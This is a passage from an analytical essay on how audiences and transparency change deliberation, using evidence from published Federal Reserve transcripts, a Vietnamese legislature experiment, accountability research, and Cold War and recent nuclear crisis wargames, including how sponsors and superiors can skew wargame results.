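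A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because the economy and the committee's membership also changed in the 1990s. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, extended the data to 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, with 5,570 individual recommendations. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member's preferred rate differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before publication, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. After publication, allowing for economic forecasts, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among regional presidents. The researchers are less confident in the overall fall than in the difference between the two groups, which remained when they compared members only with others at the same meeting.

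It is unclear why governors changed more. They may care more about their reputations, as Iaryczower and his colleagues estimate. They also work in the same place as the chairman and can argue with him before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Some disagreement may have moved to conversations that nobody taped. Hansen and his colleagues checked whether this could explain their results by leaving out all the governors except the chairman. The results became stronger, so private talks in Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

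### More preparation, fewer questions

Publication could also do some good, because members who expect outsiders to judge the transcript have a reason to study the economy harder before the meeting. Economists call this the discipline effect. The danger is that members may also hide their own views to avoid being the only one who got it wrong, which is called the conformity effect. Hansen and colleagues looked for both effects in the transcripts of Greenspan's 149 meetings, concentrating on 1989 to 1997 and on the 19 people who were members when the news broke.

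They separated the two parts of a meeting that bear on interest rates. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan, the chairman, said fairly little. In the second, he began by setting out the policy he favoured, and the others responded. Discipline should therefore appear mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

After publication, members cited many more numbers in both parts of the meeting. In the policy discussion they also spoke less often but for longer, and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members seem to have read out more prepared statements and argued less. But other causes could have contributed to these changes, including the business cycle and the Fed's light editing of the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions.

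The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones. Someone who has spent 30 years at the Fed already has a reputation, while a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a transcript. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, had once remarked that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors". The researchers estimated

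y_it = α_i + δ_t + η·E_it + φ·(T_t × E_it) + ε_it

where *y* is some feature of what member *i* said at meeting *t*, such as the number of questions. The term α_i is the member's usual behaviour, and δ_t covers everything that affected the whole committee at that meeting, including the state of the economy and any editing that affected everyone alike. *E* is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before. The number of interest is φ, which measures whether experience made a different amount of difference once members knew about the transcripts. (The last term, ε, is chance variation.)

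In the economic discussion, φ for numbers was −0.21, so a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague raised their use of numbers by about four more per meeting than the colleague did, roughly half the average before publication. The table gives the changes for all members and the extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience, as percentages of the earlier average. A dash marks a change that was not statistically significant.

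| | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newer members' extra change, economic discussion | Newer members' extra change, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10 | +30 | – | – |
| Separate statements | – | −16 | – | −34 |
| Questions | – | −29 | – | −52 |
| Numbers | +53 | +45 | +48 | +78 |

Hansen and his colleagues also used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each speech concerns each topic. Relative to veterans, newer members covered a wider range of topics in the economic discussion after publication. In the policy discussion they covered a narrower range, and by one of three measures they sounded more like their colleagues. When the researchers repeated the main analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, almost none of these effects appeared.

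The evidence that newcomers held back objections is weaker. A measure of dissent inferred from the topics suggested that they became slightly less likely to oppose Greenspan. In the direct record of voiced disagreement that Meade and Stasavage had used, the difference between newer and longer-serving members was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence better supports saying that newcomers asked fewer questions and took part less than saying that they gave in more.

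Finally, the researchers tested whether other members took notice of newer ones, using a score similar to the one that ranks web pages by their links. Topics that newer members raised became more likely to come up later when other members, including Greenspan, spoke. The researchers conclude from this that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. The score does not show whether Greenspan agreed with newer members or merely discussed the same topics, and Hansen and his colleagues do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

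### Talk, votes and decisions

Members voiced disagreement more often than they dissented in formal votes, even on the same day. Meade (2005) compiled a record of the disagreement voiced in the Greenspan years. Members disagreed with the proposed interest rate in about 30 per cent of cases during discussion, but only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents. Meade points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where researchers found dissent in 40 per cent of cases at the judges' private conference and in 9 per cent of the published decisions.

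Votes on the committee had always been public, so the transcripts gave members little new reason to change them. Yet governors almost stopped dissenting. According to Calomiris (2020), they cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993, compared with 72 by regional presidents after that year. He believes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, which would mean they moved their arguments out of public view rather than dropping them.

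It is harder to tell whether any of this changed interest rates. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) summarises transcript research in which the chairman's preferred change in rates passed almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. If so, a regional president could become much more or much less outspoken without moving the rate. Meyer wrote that he listened carefully to his colleagues because "it could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote". The finance blog Naked Capitalism, in *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), suggested that publication increased Greenspan's influence and so led to the low rates he favoured. This is plausible, since the regional presidents usually wanted higher rates than he did and moved closer to him after 1993. But he had dominated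 the committee's decisions before then too, and the drop in objections doesn't show that an objection would have succeeded.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of members' recommendations with a model. In the model, each member has an imperfect private signal of whether the economy needs higher or lower rates, and a personal leaning, which is how sure the member must be of a boom before recommending higher rates. Members want to recommend the right policy, but they also want outsiders to take them for experts. Outsiders see only the final decision when meetings are secret, but they see every recommendation when the record is published. The researchers compared members' behaviour under secrecy and publication to estimate how much each member cared about reputation, and then calculated how often members would have been right in each case.

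Publication raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, although it made members more likely to be wrong in booms. The main reason for the overall improvement was that members with a known bias towards high or low rates suppressed it to look competent and impartial. By this estimate, performing for an audience improved their advice. The conclusion depends on the model's account of which policy was right, and on treating a mistake in a boom as no worse than one in a recession.

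Not everyone became more impartial. Regional presidents began to follow local conditions more closely once outsiders could read what they said. As unemployment in a president's district went from three points below the national rate to just over three points above it, the interest rate a typical president recommended fell from 0.14 points above the committee's decision to 0.14 below. Iaryczower and his colleagues found no significant link of this kind in the years of secrecy. The presidents may have been representing their districts more faithfully, or may have wanted people at home to see them doing so, and the transcripts don't show which.

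### Web pages for Vietnamese delegates

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) could choose which delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly received extra publicity. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. Vietnam is a single-party state, but delegates may question ministers in public. Anyone could already read their questions, but only by searching transcripts of 200 pages or more. The experiment raised scrutiny by making each chosen delegate's words easy to find.

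The researchers started with 493 delegates and left out members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and five celebrities whom the newspaper wanted on the site. That left 462. They grouped these by whether central or local authorities had nominated them, whether they served full time, whether they were past retirement age and how many questions they had asked before. Within each group they picked delegates at random, giving 144 a page and leaving 318 as a control group. From January 2010 VietnamNet introduced two delegates a day, with a photograph and biography. Just before the session in May and June, each of the 144 received a hand-delivered letter saying that the newspaper would post all their speeches and questions. Each page carried a daily scorecard showing how many questions the delegate had asked, how many were critical of the government, and how this compared with other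 delegates. Readers opened individual pages more than 800,000 times.

On average, the pages had no measurable effect. The change in the number of questions asked since the previous session differed by only 0.016 questions between the 144 delegates and the control group. The share of critical questions did not differ significantly either. Around 70 per cent of delegates never spoke in question sessions anyway, so many had little to cut back.

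But where more constituents could read the pages, the pages reduced both the number of questions and the share that were critical. For each additional internet subscription per 100 residents of a delegate's province, the number fell by 0.18 and the critical share by 1.9 percentage points. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight subscriptions per 100 people, that means about one question fewer and a drop of more than 12 points in the critical share. The effect was smaller when the researchers compared the session with the average of the five before it. In the same well-connected provinces, delegates with pages made more speeches about draft laws, which did not require confronting a minister and so seem to have let them look busier while avoiding trouble.

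Malesky and his colleagues randomly assigned which delegates got pages, but they did not randomize internet access. The best-connected provinces are also richer and more urban, and their delegates may differ in ways the researchers could not fully control for. The average province had only about 1.3 internet subscriptions per 100 people, so the largest estimates depend heavily on two cities. Where hardly anyone was online, delegates with pages asked slightly more questions, if anything. James Anderson of the World Bank disputed the negative reading in a reply, *Sunshine works*.

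The delegates had some reason to be careful. In the 2011 election, those with pages were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mostly because the authorities did not nominate them again. Among those with pages who did stand, each question asked was associated with a vote share about six points lower, whereas delegates without pages gained from asking. Malesky and his colleagues advise caution about this last comparison because it involved few delegates. They contrast Vietnam with Uganda, where a pilot study found that members of parliament with published scorecards were 50 per cent more likely to take part in later sessions. Uganda holds competitive elections, so politicians there benefit when voters see a good record. In Vietnam, the leaders a delegate might embarrass could end that delegate's career.

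### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

Psychologists have studied the same problem under the name accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments and found that accountability sometimes reduced errors of judgement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made them worse.

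Accountability helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. They then have to prepare for objections from any side, so they look at more of the evidence and notice weaknesses in their own case. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, or if it judges how people reached a decision rather than whether it turned out well. When people know the audience's opinion in advance, many adopt it without much thought because that is easier. People who have already committed to a choice put their effort into defending it instead of examining it.

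Accountability can change how people think as well as what they say. In several of the experiments, people who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to explain themselves made fewer errors, while those who found out afterwards did not. The timing would not have mattered if accountability changed only what people reported. Even the kind of accountability that reduces errors may lead people who want to appear thorough to give weight to irrelevant details.

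These conditions fit the Fed well, though the psychologists did not have it in mind. Members prepared their economic presentations without knowing what a reader five years later would think, and newer members brought more data and covered more varied topics in them. In the policy discussion, which opened with the chairman's opinion, newer members said less and asked fewer questions. Vietnamese delegates also knew what the party leadership did not want to hear.

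In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a mock meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before agencies impose more of it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that support the usual advice to judge people by their reasoning, and points out what those experiments miss.

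### From the committee room to the exercise

The tendency to ask fewer questions and stay close to the leader's opinion should carry over to policy simulations, and may well be stronger there. Players have less reason to point out a mistake, because keeping quiet about it harms nobody, whereas at the Fed it may help cause a recession. They may also be more cautious because a superior could hear about a remark the next morning, rather than read it five years later. The effect should be greatest for junior players and in exercises where the player acting as head of government states a preference first. Organisers who read the transcript of such a session should not take silence for agreement.

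Under a non-attribution rule, players are in roughly the same position as Fed members before 1993, who spoke in front of colleagues but didn't expect outsiders to read what they said. Those members voiced disagreement fairly freely and then mostly voted together. An exercise that records only each team's final move will therefore miss most of the disagreement, whether or not there is an outside audience.

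The improvement in preparation is much less likely to carry over to simulations. Fed members had weeks between meetings to gather data and met the same colleagues eight times a year, so a reputation for hard work was worth having. Players often receive the scenario on the day and may never meet as a group again. A player who acts in their own professional role and gets the papers a week in advance might prepare harder because of a recording, but an expert in one field who is asked to play a foreign minister has little chance to do so in an afternoon.

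We shouldn't expect concern for reputation to correct players' biases the way it seems to have done at the Fed. Anyone who reads a Fed transcript five years later knows what happened to inflation and unemployment and can judge who was right, so members who want to look competent have a reason to try to be correct. In an exercise, the control team invents what happens next, and no later event can prove a player wrong about how an imaginary rival would have responded. Players can look competent only by persuading the people present, so the safest way to protect their reputation is to say what those people already believe.

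## Do players in crisis games treat the decisions as real?

Players absorbed in an invented crisis have a reason to resist the disapproval of others in the room, but it is hard to measure how much an imaginary outcome matters to them. The crisis games that American officials and strategists have played since the 1950s give some idea. Many of these games dealt with confrontations with the Soviet Union, and the people who ran them disagreed early on about the games' value.

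### The dispute inside RAND

In 1964, three researchers at the RAND Corporation argued about crisis games in a series of drafts. The drafts circulated in RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reissued the whole exchange because Robert Levine thought it was still relevant.

Levine objected that games rely on "ersatz history", a story that departs from anything that has happened, and "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they stand in for. He expected both substitutions to bias the hypotheses that games produce. He also thought that playing through one plausible scenario would make it seem more probable than the scenarios nobody had played. He warned that if a game result is worded like a confirmed policy conclusion, people may well read it as one, even if the game has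 no value as evidence.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, replied that only a game can show how two sides misunderstand each other, because one analyst, or one team working together, cannot misunderstand itself. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which can see the other's planning. He compared the problem to drawing a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the face cannot tell how hard it is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. Two separated teams will bluff, bargain and misread each other's threats, and the misreadings are real even though the crisis is simulated.

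William Jones answered the complaint about invented history by saying that a designer could start from that day's newspapers and add only future equipment, since disputes such as the one over Cyprus would probably still be going on a few years later. He did not think such games were perfect for deciding which weapons to buy, but he thought some procedures were worse, such as refighting the last war.

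Schelling was probably right about misperception, but his reply does not answer Levine's main objection. Levine doubted that the players would choose as leaders do, and separating the teams does not address that doubt. Performing for teammates can also cause misperception. If a team sends a harsh note because its members want to look tough to one another, the other team will be genuinely alarmed, and the organisers will record a real misperception.

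### Three games and a cautious verdict

In the same year, Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) reported on three RAND games about crises set in Europe in the late 1960s. Jones had designed the procedures, and Averch and Lavin thanked Levine as one of the participants. A blue team played the United States, a red team played the Soviet Union, and a control team played everyone else. The first game took two afternoons, the second five mornings, and the third two weeks, with the blue team split into a political and a military section.

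Averch and Lavin concluded that crisis games have "poor predictive qualities" and are "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena". They wrote that no game can reproduce the emotions of a real crisis, and that players usually lack the knowledge and experience of the officials they represent. Real governments also resist and water down decisions, even a president's, while a game team's decision simply takes effect. They noted that every other way of studying crises has similar limits, and still recommended games for finding questions and generating theories to test by other means.

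Their account of play shows that the set-up of a game can push players towards escalation even without an audience. The two sides could communicate only through formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which the control team screened. They had no ambassadors or deniable go-betweens, so a diplomatic note without a military move behind it tended to look weak, and attempts to calm the crisis looked like retreat. The red teams, who played the Soviet Union, persisted further than it had in any real crisis. In the third game, the red team learned that a key country was wavering and told the control team that it was willing to accept the other side's terms. The control team then changed that country's behaviour to keep the exercise going. A record of only how far the crisis went would not show that the red team had been ready to settle.

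The control team also had trouble with public opinion, which Averch and Lavin thought impossible to simulate adequately. The best tactic they found was to report that opinion was divided or that countries were waiting to see. The scenario therefore gave players only a very faint audience, but a real one was close by. From the second game on, a member of the control team sat in and noted the arguments for each decision and the minority views that lost. These notes are valuable because they preserve disagreement that the final move would hide, but they also mean that players argued in front of an organiser who was recording them.

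### The case for immersion

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, make the fullest argument that games can feel real enough to matter. They say that readers half believe a story while reading it and sort fact from invention a moment later, depending partly on whether they can act on what the story says. Readers of a novel can't, so they disbelieve it easily. Players must act, and to keep up their roles they have to think as if the invented world were real. They therefore suspend disbelief twice, once when they enter their roles and again when they use those roles to build the story. The result is a "story-living experience", in which players feel responsible for what happens.

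The neuroscience behind this is thin. In one experiment Perla and McGrady cite, students read a passage that made it sound uncertain whether George Washington would become the first US president. They then took longer than other students to confirm that he had. Perla and McGrady say the experiment "doesn't prove much", and it tested reading rather than play.

In Perla and McGrady's account, other people are part of what makes a game absorbing. Players present themselves, and often their organisations, to one another, and keeping up that presentation helps to sustain the fiction. Removing the audience to stop players performing might therefore weaken their immersion. Perla and McGrady also recognise that players sometimes behave in ways they wouldn't in reality because "it's only a game".

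Players' own reports support the claim that games can be gripping. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran a long series at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared leaving a game to waking from a vivid dream. Of 77 participants in MIT games, 64.9 per cent reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement, according to work by the political scientist Reid Pauly cited in Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). Schelling recalled that participants came to see the game as "either real or as one that could be real".

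The best-known testimony comes from John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games that Schelling developed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's work, treats this as perhaps the best illustration that the games were realistic. McNaughton's opinion deserves some weight because few people have experienced both a crisis game and a real crisis so close together. Still, this was a single remark by one man, and he said only that the two were alike, not that he or anyone else had made the same choices in both.

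Emotional involvement is also a poor guide to how much the invented outcome matters to a player. A player can be tense because millions of imaginary people may die, or because a general has just asked a question the player can't answer. Both would count as intense involvement on a questionnaire, but only the first would help the player resist pressure from others in the room.

Strong feelings can make a game more persuasive without making it more accurate. In June 2001, former officials played Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady use the game as an example of getting the facts wrong, because that rate made the catastrophe practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror", and said he had concluded from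 the game that public health was a national security issue for which the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but an exaggerated infection rate was a bad reason for thinking so. This is close to what Levine had feared, except that here a player drew the policy conclusion.

### Two Cold War Games

Emery uses RAND's archives to reconstruct how its mathematics and social science divisions each built a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s, with very different levels of realism. The mathematicians wanted a game they could repeat and eventually use to test strategies. A few players jointly managed 19 countries with simplified economies, using pegs and chips on a board. A first hydrogen bomb attack destroyed fixed shares of the target's capital (50 per cent), population (30 per cent) and military forces (30 per cent). In one early game, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs,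 and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round also ended in atomic war.

The social scientists thought this absurd and wrote their own game. They played it four times in 1955 and 1956, and no round led to the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists on each region played the governments and could try anything that the referees judged feasible. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. In the last round, 13 team members, including three senior officials from the State Department, spent nearly all their time on the game for a month.

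Emery attributes the difference to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist who later ran a version at MIT, described "a sense of crushing responsibility" and said play was sometimes exhausting. One MIT student, a staunch Democrat who had played the United States, said afterwards of the Republican secretary of state, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles."

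The comparison can't prove the point, because the two games also differed in rules, players and length, and Emery grants that nobody knows for certain why players in the mathematicians' game used the bomb so readily. But it does count against the idea that players are careful with the bomb because they are being watched. The mathematicians could see one another's boards, and they still weren't careful with the bomb when it was presented as a row of percentages.

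The social scientists' restraint is also weaker evidence about governments than it seems. Most teams had to act as they thought their governments would, but the American team could pursue whatever strategy it thought best, regardless of the administration's policy or domestic politics. Its caution shows what a group of well-informed Americans thought wise, not what they expected President Eisenhower to do.

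### Moves and the reasons given for them

The records of the two RAND games contain no explicit moral arguments. Emery believes that the players in the social scientists' game still made moral choices, but left out moral language because their profession treated it as emotional and inexpert. He cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied nuclear weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the 1980s and 1990s and found that they thought about the ethics of their work in private, each convinced that their colleagues did not.

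If the same was true at RAND, the audience changed what players said more than what they did. This is plausible because players needed moves that would hold up against an opponent, but their reasons only had to satisfy the people listening. The rules of the social scientists' game put more pressure on players to justify their moves, because a referee could order any player to explain a move in writing and then challenge the explanation. Something similar happened at the Federal Reserve, where publication changed the discussion much more clearly than it changed interest rates.

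Davison noticed a different gap. Players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in classrooms and publications, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, usually became just as cautious once they had to decide in the game. Their published opinions are at least as likely to have been the performance as their decisions in the game. An author who demands boldness impresses readers without ever having to deal with the Soviet reply, whereas players received that reply the next day.

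Emery's reading has two problems. He admits that self-interest is an equally plausible explanation for restraint, since a nuclear war would have been a disaster for every side. Silence about morality can also mean either that players suppressed moral thoughts or that they never had them, and we could only tell which by comparing the official record with something they wrote privately at the time.

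Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined players' stated reasons in a much larger set of games. It covered 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included senior officials and officers. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. Pauly searched the game records for five kinds of reason for not using them, and a single game could contain several. The counts below come from Ludvik's review.

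| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | What it means | Games in which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | The weapons are unnecessary or would not do the job | 9 |
| Reputation | Others would condemn the use | 8 |
| Ethics | Using them would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Use would weaken the tradition of not using them | 1 |

"Reputation" in this table mostly means how the world, the American public and allies would see the United States, not how colleagues would see the player. A summary of the article says players worried that "their reputations would suffer", which could suggest embarrassment in front of the other players. But Pauly describes the worry as one about "global, domestic, allied, or peer reputational costs", and only "peer" is ambiguous. The other audiences belong to the scenario, and a player who considers them is doing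 the job properly. The eight games therefore should not be counted as cases of performance, and the counts cannot show how often players were also thinking of the people beside them.

Ludvik admires Pauly's use of game records but, after consulting the online appendix, found roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for example, participants said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action they faced and also feared escalation. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence alone, but Ludvik thinks practicality fits as well. In DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Pauly classed this as ambiguous, but Ludvik would accept practicality.

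Ludvik also questions what the counts can prove. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and practicality in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so nobody can say whether any of them would have been enough to stop a player from using nuclear weapons. The appendix gives little detail about the scenarios, describing the first game only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect nuclear weapons to play a part.

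Ludvik and Emery draw opposite conclusions from the shortage of moral talk. Ludvik thinks policymakers with a deep moral taboo against nuclear weapons would have mentioned it, so their silence suggests that few had one. Emery thinks the profession's habits kept moral talk out of the conversation. Ludvik's inference is risky if officials believed that a moral objection would make them look like amateurs, because the records would then understate how many had one. Emery's explanation is hard to refute, since he can count any restraint as a silent moral choice. The players' moves are firmer evidence here than what they said, and in 24 of 26 games they did not use nuclear weapons.

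Even so, the audience can influence players' moves. A group may avoid nuclear use only because it expects its superiors to disapprove, and these records don't show whether a group held back for that reason or because it feared the imagined war.

### One crisis, 115 teams

Jacquelyn Schneider's International Crisis Wargame series had 580 players in 115 teams. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) examined how cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command systems would affect the risk of nuclear war.

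Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State" and chose its own head of state and ministers. In the first scenario, "Other State", a neighbour of equal strength, had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and taken over the region. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, a similar weakness in their own nuclear command, both, or neither. Teams wrote a joint plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and each player then filled in an individual survey. Both scenarios together took about three hours.

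No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second, although 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert. All the teams that used them had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21 per cent of those without a weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those with one. Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in a new weapon was more dangerous than fear of a new weakness.

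Players seem to have taken the story seriously. Many plans discussed a port in the disputed region that appeared only in the briefing booklet and that no facilitator had pointed out. Over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway, which suggests that they were drawing on their own beliefs about cyber war. One player reported having been "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". The team could have been treating the decision seriously or enjoying the game, and it may well have been both. Either way, the team overrode one member, so its move does not show what each member would have done alone.

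Emery found silence about suffering at RAND, but these players did mention it. One team wanted to retake its territory while limiting the loss of civilian lives, and a player said the decision not to use nuclear weapons was meant to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths". These players were more varied than Pauly's officials and lived in a different time, so the contrast doesn't explain the earlier silence. It does show that the format of a crisis game doesn't prevent people from giving humane reasons.

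By Schelling's definition, this series was not a game. The teams had no opponent, nobody ruled on their plans, and the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first. *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider's archive record of the series, describes it as one-sided and without adjudication. The researchers accepted this because identical conditions let them compare teams directly. The comparison between groups can be sound even if players were more cautious than real leaders, provided that the presence of other people in the room shifted every group's decisions in the same direction by about the same amount. Such a shift would still distort the 9 per cent figure.

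### A game compared with a survey

SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, has live opponents, unlike the International Crisis Wargame, but much less of a story. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used it to ask whether having smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons makes leaders more likely to cross the nuclear threshold. Three players, each controlling an abstract country named after a colour, competed over five rounds for the best score, which they earned by building towns, cities and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the three had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large ones, and in 216 games they also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

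The players recreated a good deal of real diplomacy. They asked for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, offered one another protection, and made and broke alliances. Schelling said only separate decision-makers could produce this sort of interaction.

Reddie and Goldblum then surveyed 208 people on the same question. Respondents advised the leader of a country through three similar crises, with the same two sets of weapons. The percentages below are based on the researchers' statistical estimates.

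| | Large weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Game: someone used a nuclear weapon | 73 | 73 |
| Game, leaving out the final round | 61 | 66 |
| Survey: respondent recommended nuclear use | 33 | 64 |
| Survey: nuclear use was the top recommendation | 9 | 15 |

Having smaller weapons made almost no difference in the game, but in the survey it nearly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use. (The article's text gives a slightly lower estimate than its results table, which would make the 64 per cent about 60.) Only the difference in the third row was statistically significant. Someone who relied on the survey would have warned that smaller weapons make nuclear war much more likely, though the game gave little evidence of that.

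The fourth row suggests why the survey gave such a strong result. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, so they could add a small nuclear strike without giving up any other action. When they had to put one action first, few chose the strike, and the effect of the smaller weapons was no longer statistically significant. In the game, players gave up a token to prepare any action and could expect retaliation from a person who was also trying to win. Survey respondents gave up no tokens, faced no retaliation, and had no group to answer to.

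This does not mean the game was closer to reality. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games, which resembles neither the historical record nor the caution of the officials Pauly studied. Part of the reason is that SIGNAL rewards a high score, and many players were probably looking for moves that would raise theirs. Knowing when the game would end also had some effect, since nobody could retaliate after the last round, but most games went nuclear even with that round removed. The players were volunteers, participants from a Berkeley laboratory and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They joined through a web browser and had little reputation at risk with one another.

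An audience is only one possible explanation for the difference between 73 per cent in SIGNAL and 9 per cent in the International Crisis Wargame. Players in the second game sat with colleagues and had to agree on a plan, but that game also had a richer story, more experienced players and no score, and any of these could have produced more restraint. Reddie and Goldblum mention a forthcoming comparison of the online game with a board game, a tabletop exercise and the survey. Moving the players into one room while keeping the question the same would come closer to isolating the effect of company, though a tabletop exercise also adds discussion and a facilitator.

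## What changes when superiors, sponsors or cameras are in the room?

Being watched matters more to players when the audience includes a commanding officer, the sponsor who paid for the exercise, or a journalist, because these people can use what they see in an appraisal or a news story. Some of them can also change the exercise while it is running, which the classmates and strangers in the laboratory experiments could not do. A policy simulation can therefore give a misleading result even if every player chose as they would have in private.

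### Superiors who change the game

Most of the evidence about superiors comes from people who run wargames for a living. Downes-Martin (2014), a research professor at the US Naval War College with more than 30 years' experience, wrote *The Three Witches of War Gaming*. The witches are the game director's own bosses, the senior players and the sponsor. He thinks all of them are tempted to interfere because successful senior people overrate their control over events and often believe they already know the answer. Many were never game designers, and those who were have usually lost the skill.

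He describes two cases he witnessed. In one, a senior leader above the game director joined the sponsor's representative in demanding changes in the middle of a major game. The director objected but was overruled. Analysts could no longer compare players' actions before and after the change, and the sponsor lost information it needed. In the other, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play. The director did not stand up to the officer, and the active-duty four-star officer who had sponsored the game got much poorer results.

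In both cases, senior people changed the rules. Downes-Martin gives no example of a junior player deferring to a senior one. The closest measured evidence of such deference is still the drop in questions from newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee.

Practitioners report that players react to who is watching. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways professional military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) write that players often modify their behaviour when they think officials from their own command, service or agency are observing, and may do the same if they know who will receive the report. They give this as the reason most professional military games have a non-attribution policy. A wider audience can also keep a subject from coming up, and they see no easy solution to this. An analyst reading the record of such a game will find no trace of the missing subject,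 whereas a half-hearted argument can at least be noticed.

### Players who defend their service

Weuve and colleagues warn that some players will not go against the norms of their service or their branch of it, and mention how much the US Air Force's self-respect depends on winning control of the air. An officer whose service is about to buy a new missile would find it awkward to make a move that shows the missile is useless, particularly with people from a rival service at the table.

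*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a meeting of seventeen experienced American wargamers about what makes a game trustworthy. Half of them worked out how somebody might rig one on purpose. Their list includes letting the sponsor lead the friendly side, choosing players with an interest in the result, putting a concept's advocates among the adjudicators, and leaving cyber attacks out of a game about missile targeting. The group imagined these methods and did not report catching anyone using them. It concluded that deception in wargames comes at best from people who are sure they are right, and at worst from careerism, corruption and hostility to other services.

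The group also listed obstacles to honest games, including that military organisations resist any game their own side could lose and that taking part in a wargame has no effect on an officer's later career. Both could be true, though they seem to conflict. If playing well earns nothing and losing is embarrassing, a player has good reason to avoid risks and little reason to look for the best move.

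### Sponsors who want an answer

A sponsor can get the desired result without putting pressure on any player. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College explains how in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint. The sponsor's staff do the planning and evaluation before the event, under controlled conditions. The sponsor then picks the participants and moderators, who spend the event discussing work that is already finished. The report presents the staff's earlier conclusions as what "the game demonstrated". The players may be sincere, because the sponsor chose people who would agree.

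Rubel thinks this problem probably can't be fixed as long as large procurement budgets, power and careers depend on the results. The only remedy he suggests is for the Pentagon or Congress to appoint a kind of inspector general for wargames.

Staff sometimes guess wrongly what a sponsor wants. Downes-Martin recalls that a sponsor's staff once briefed him on their boss's top objective and saw no need for him to meet their boss. He refused to go on until he had asked in person, and the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff in front of them. Had he taken their word, they would have spent a great deal of effort on the wrong objective.

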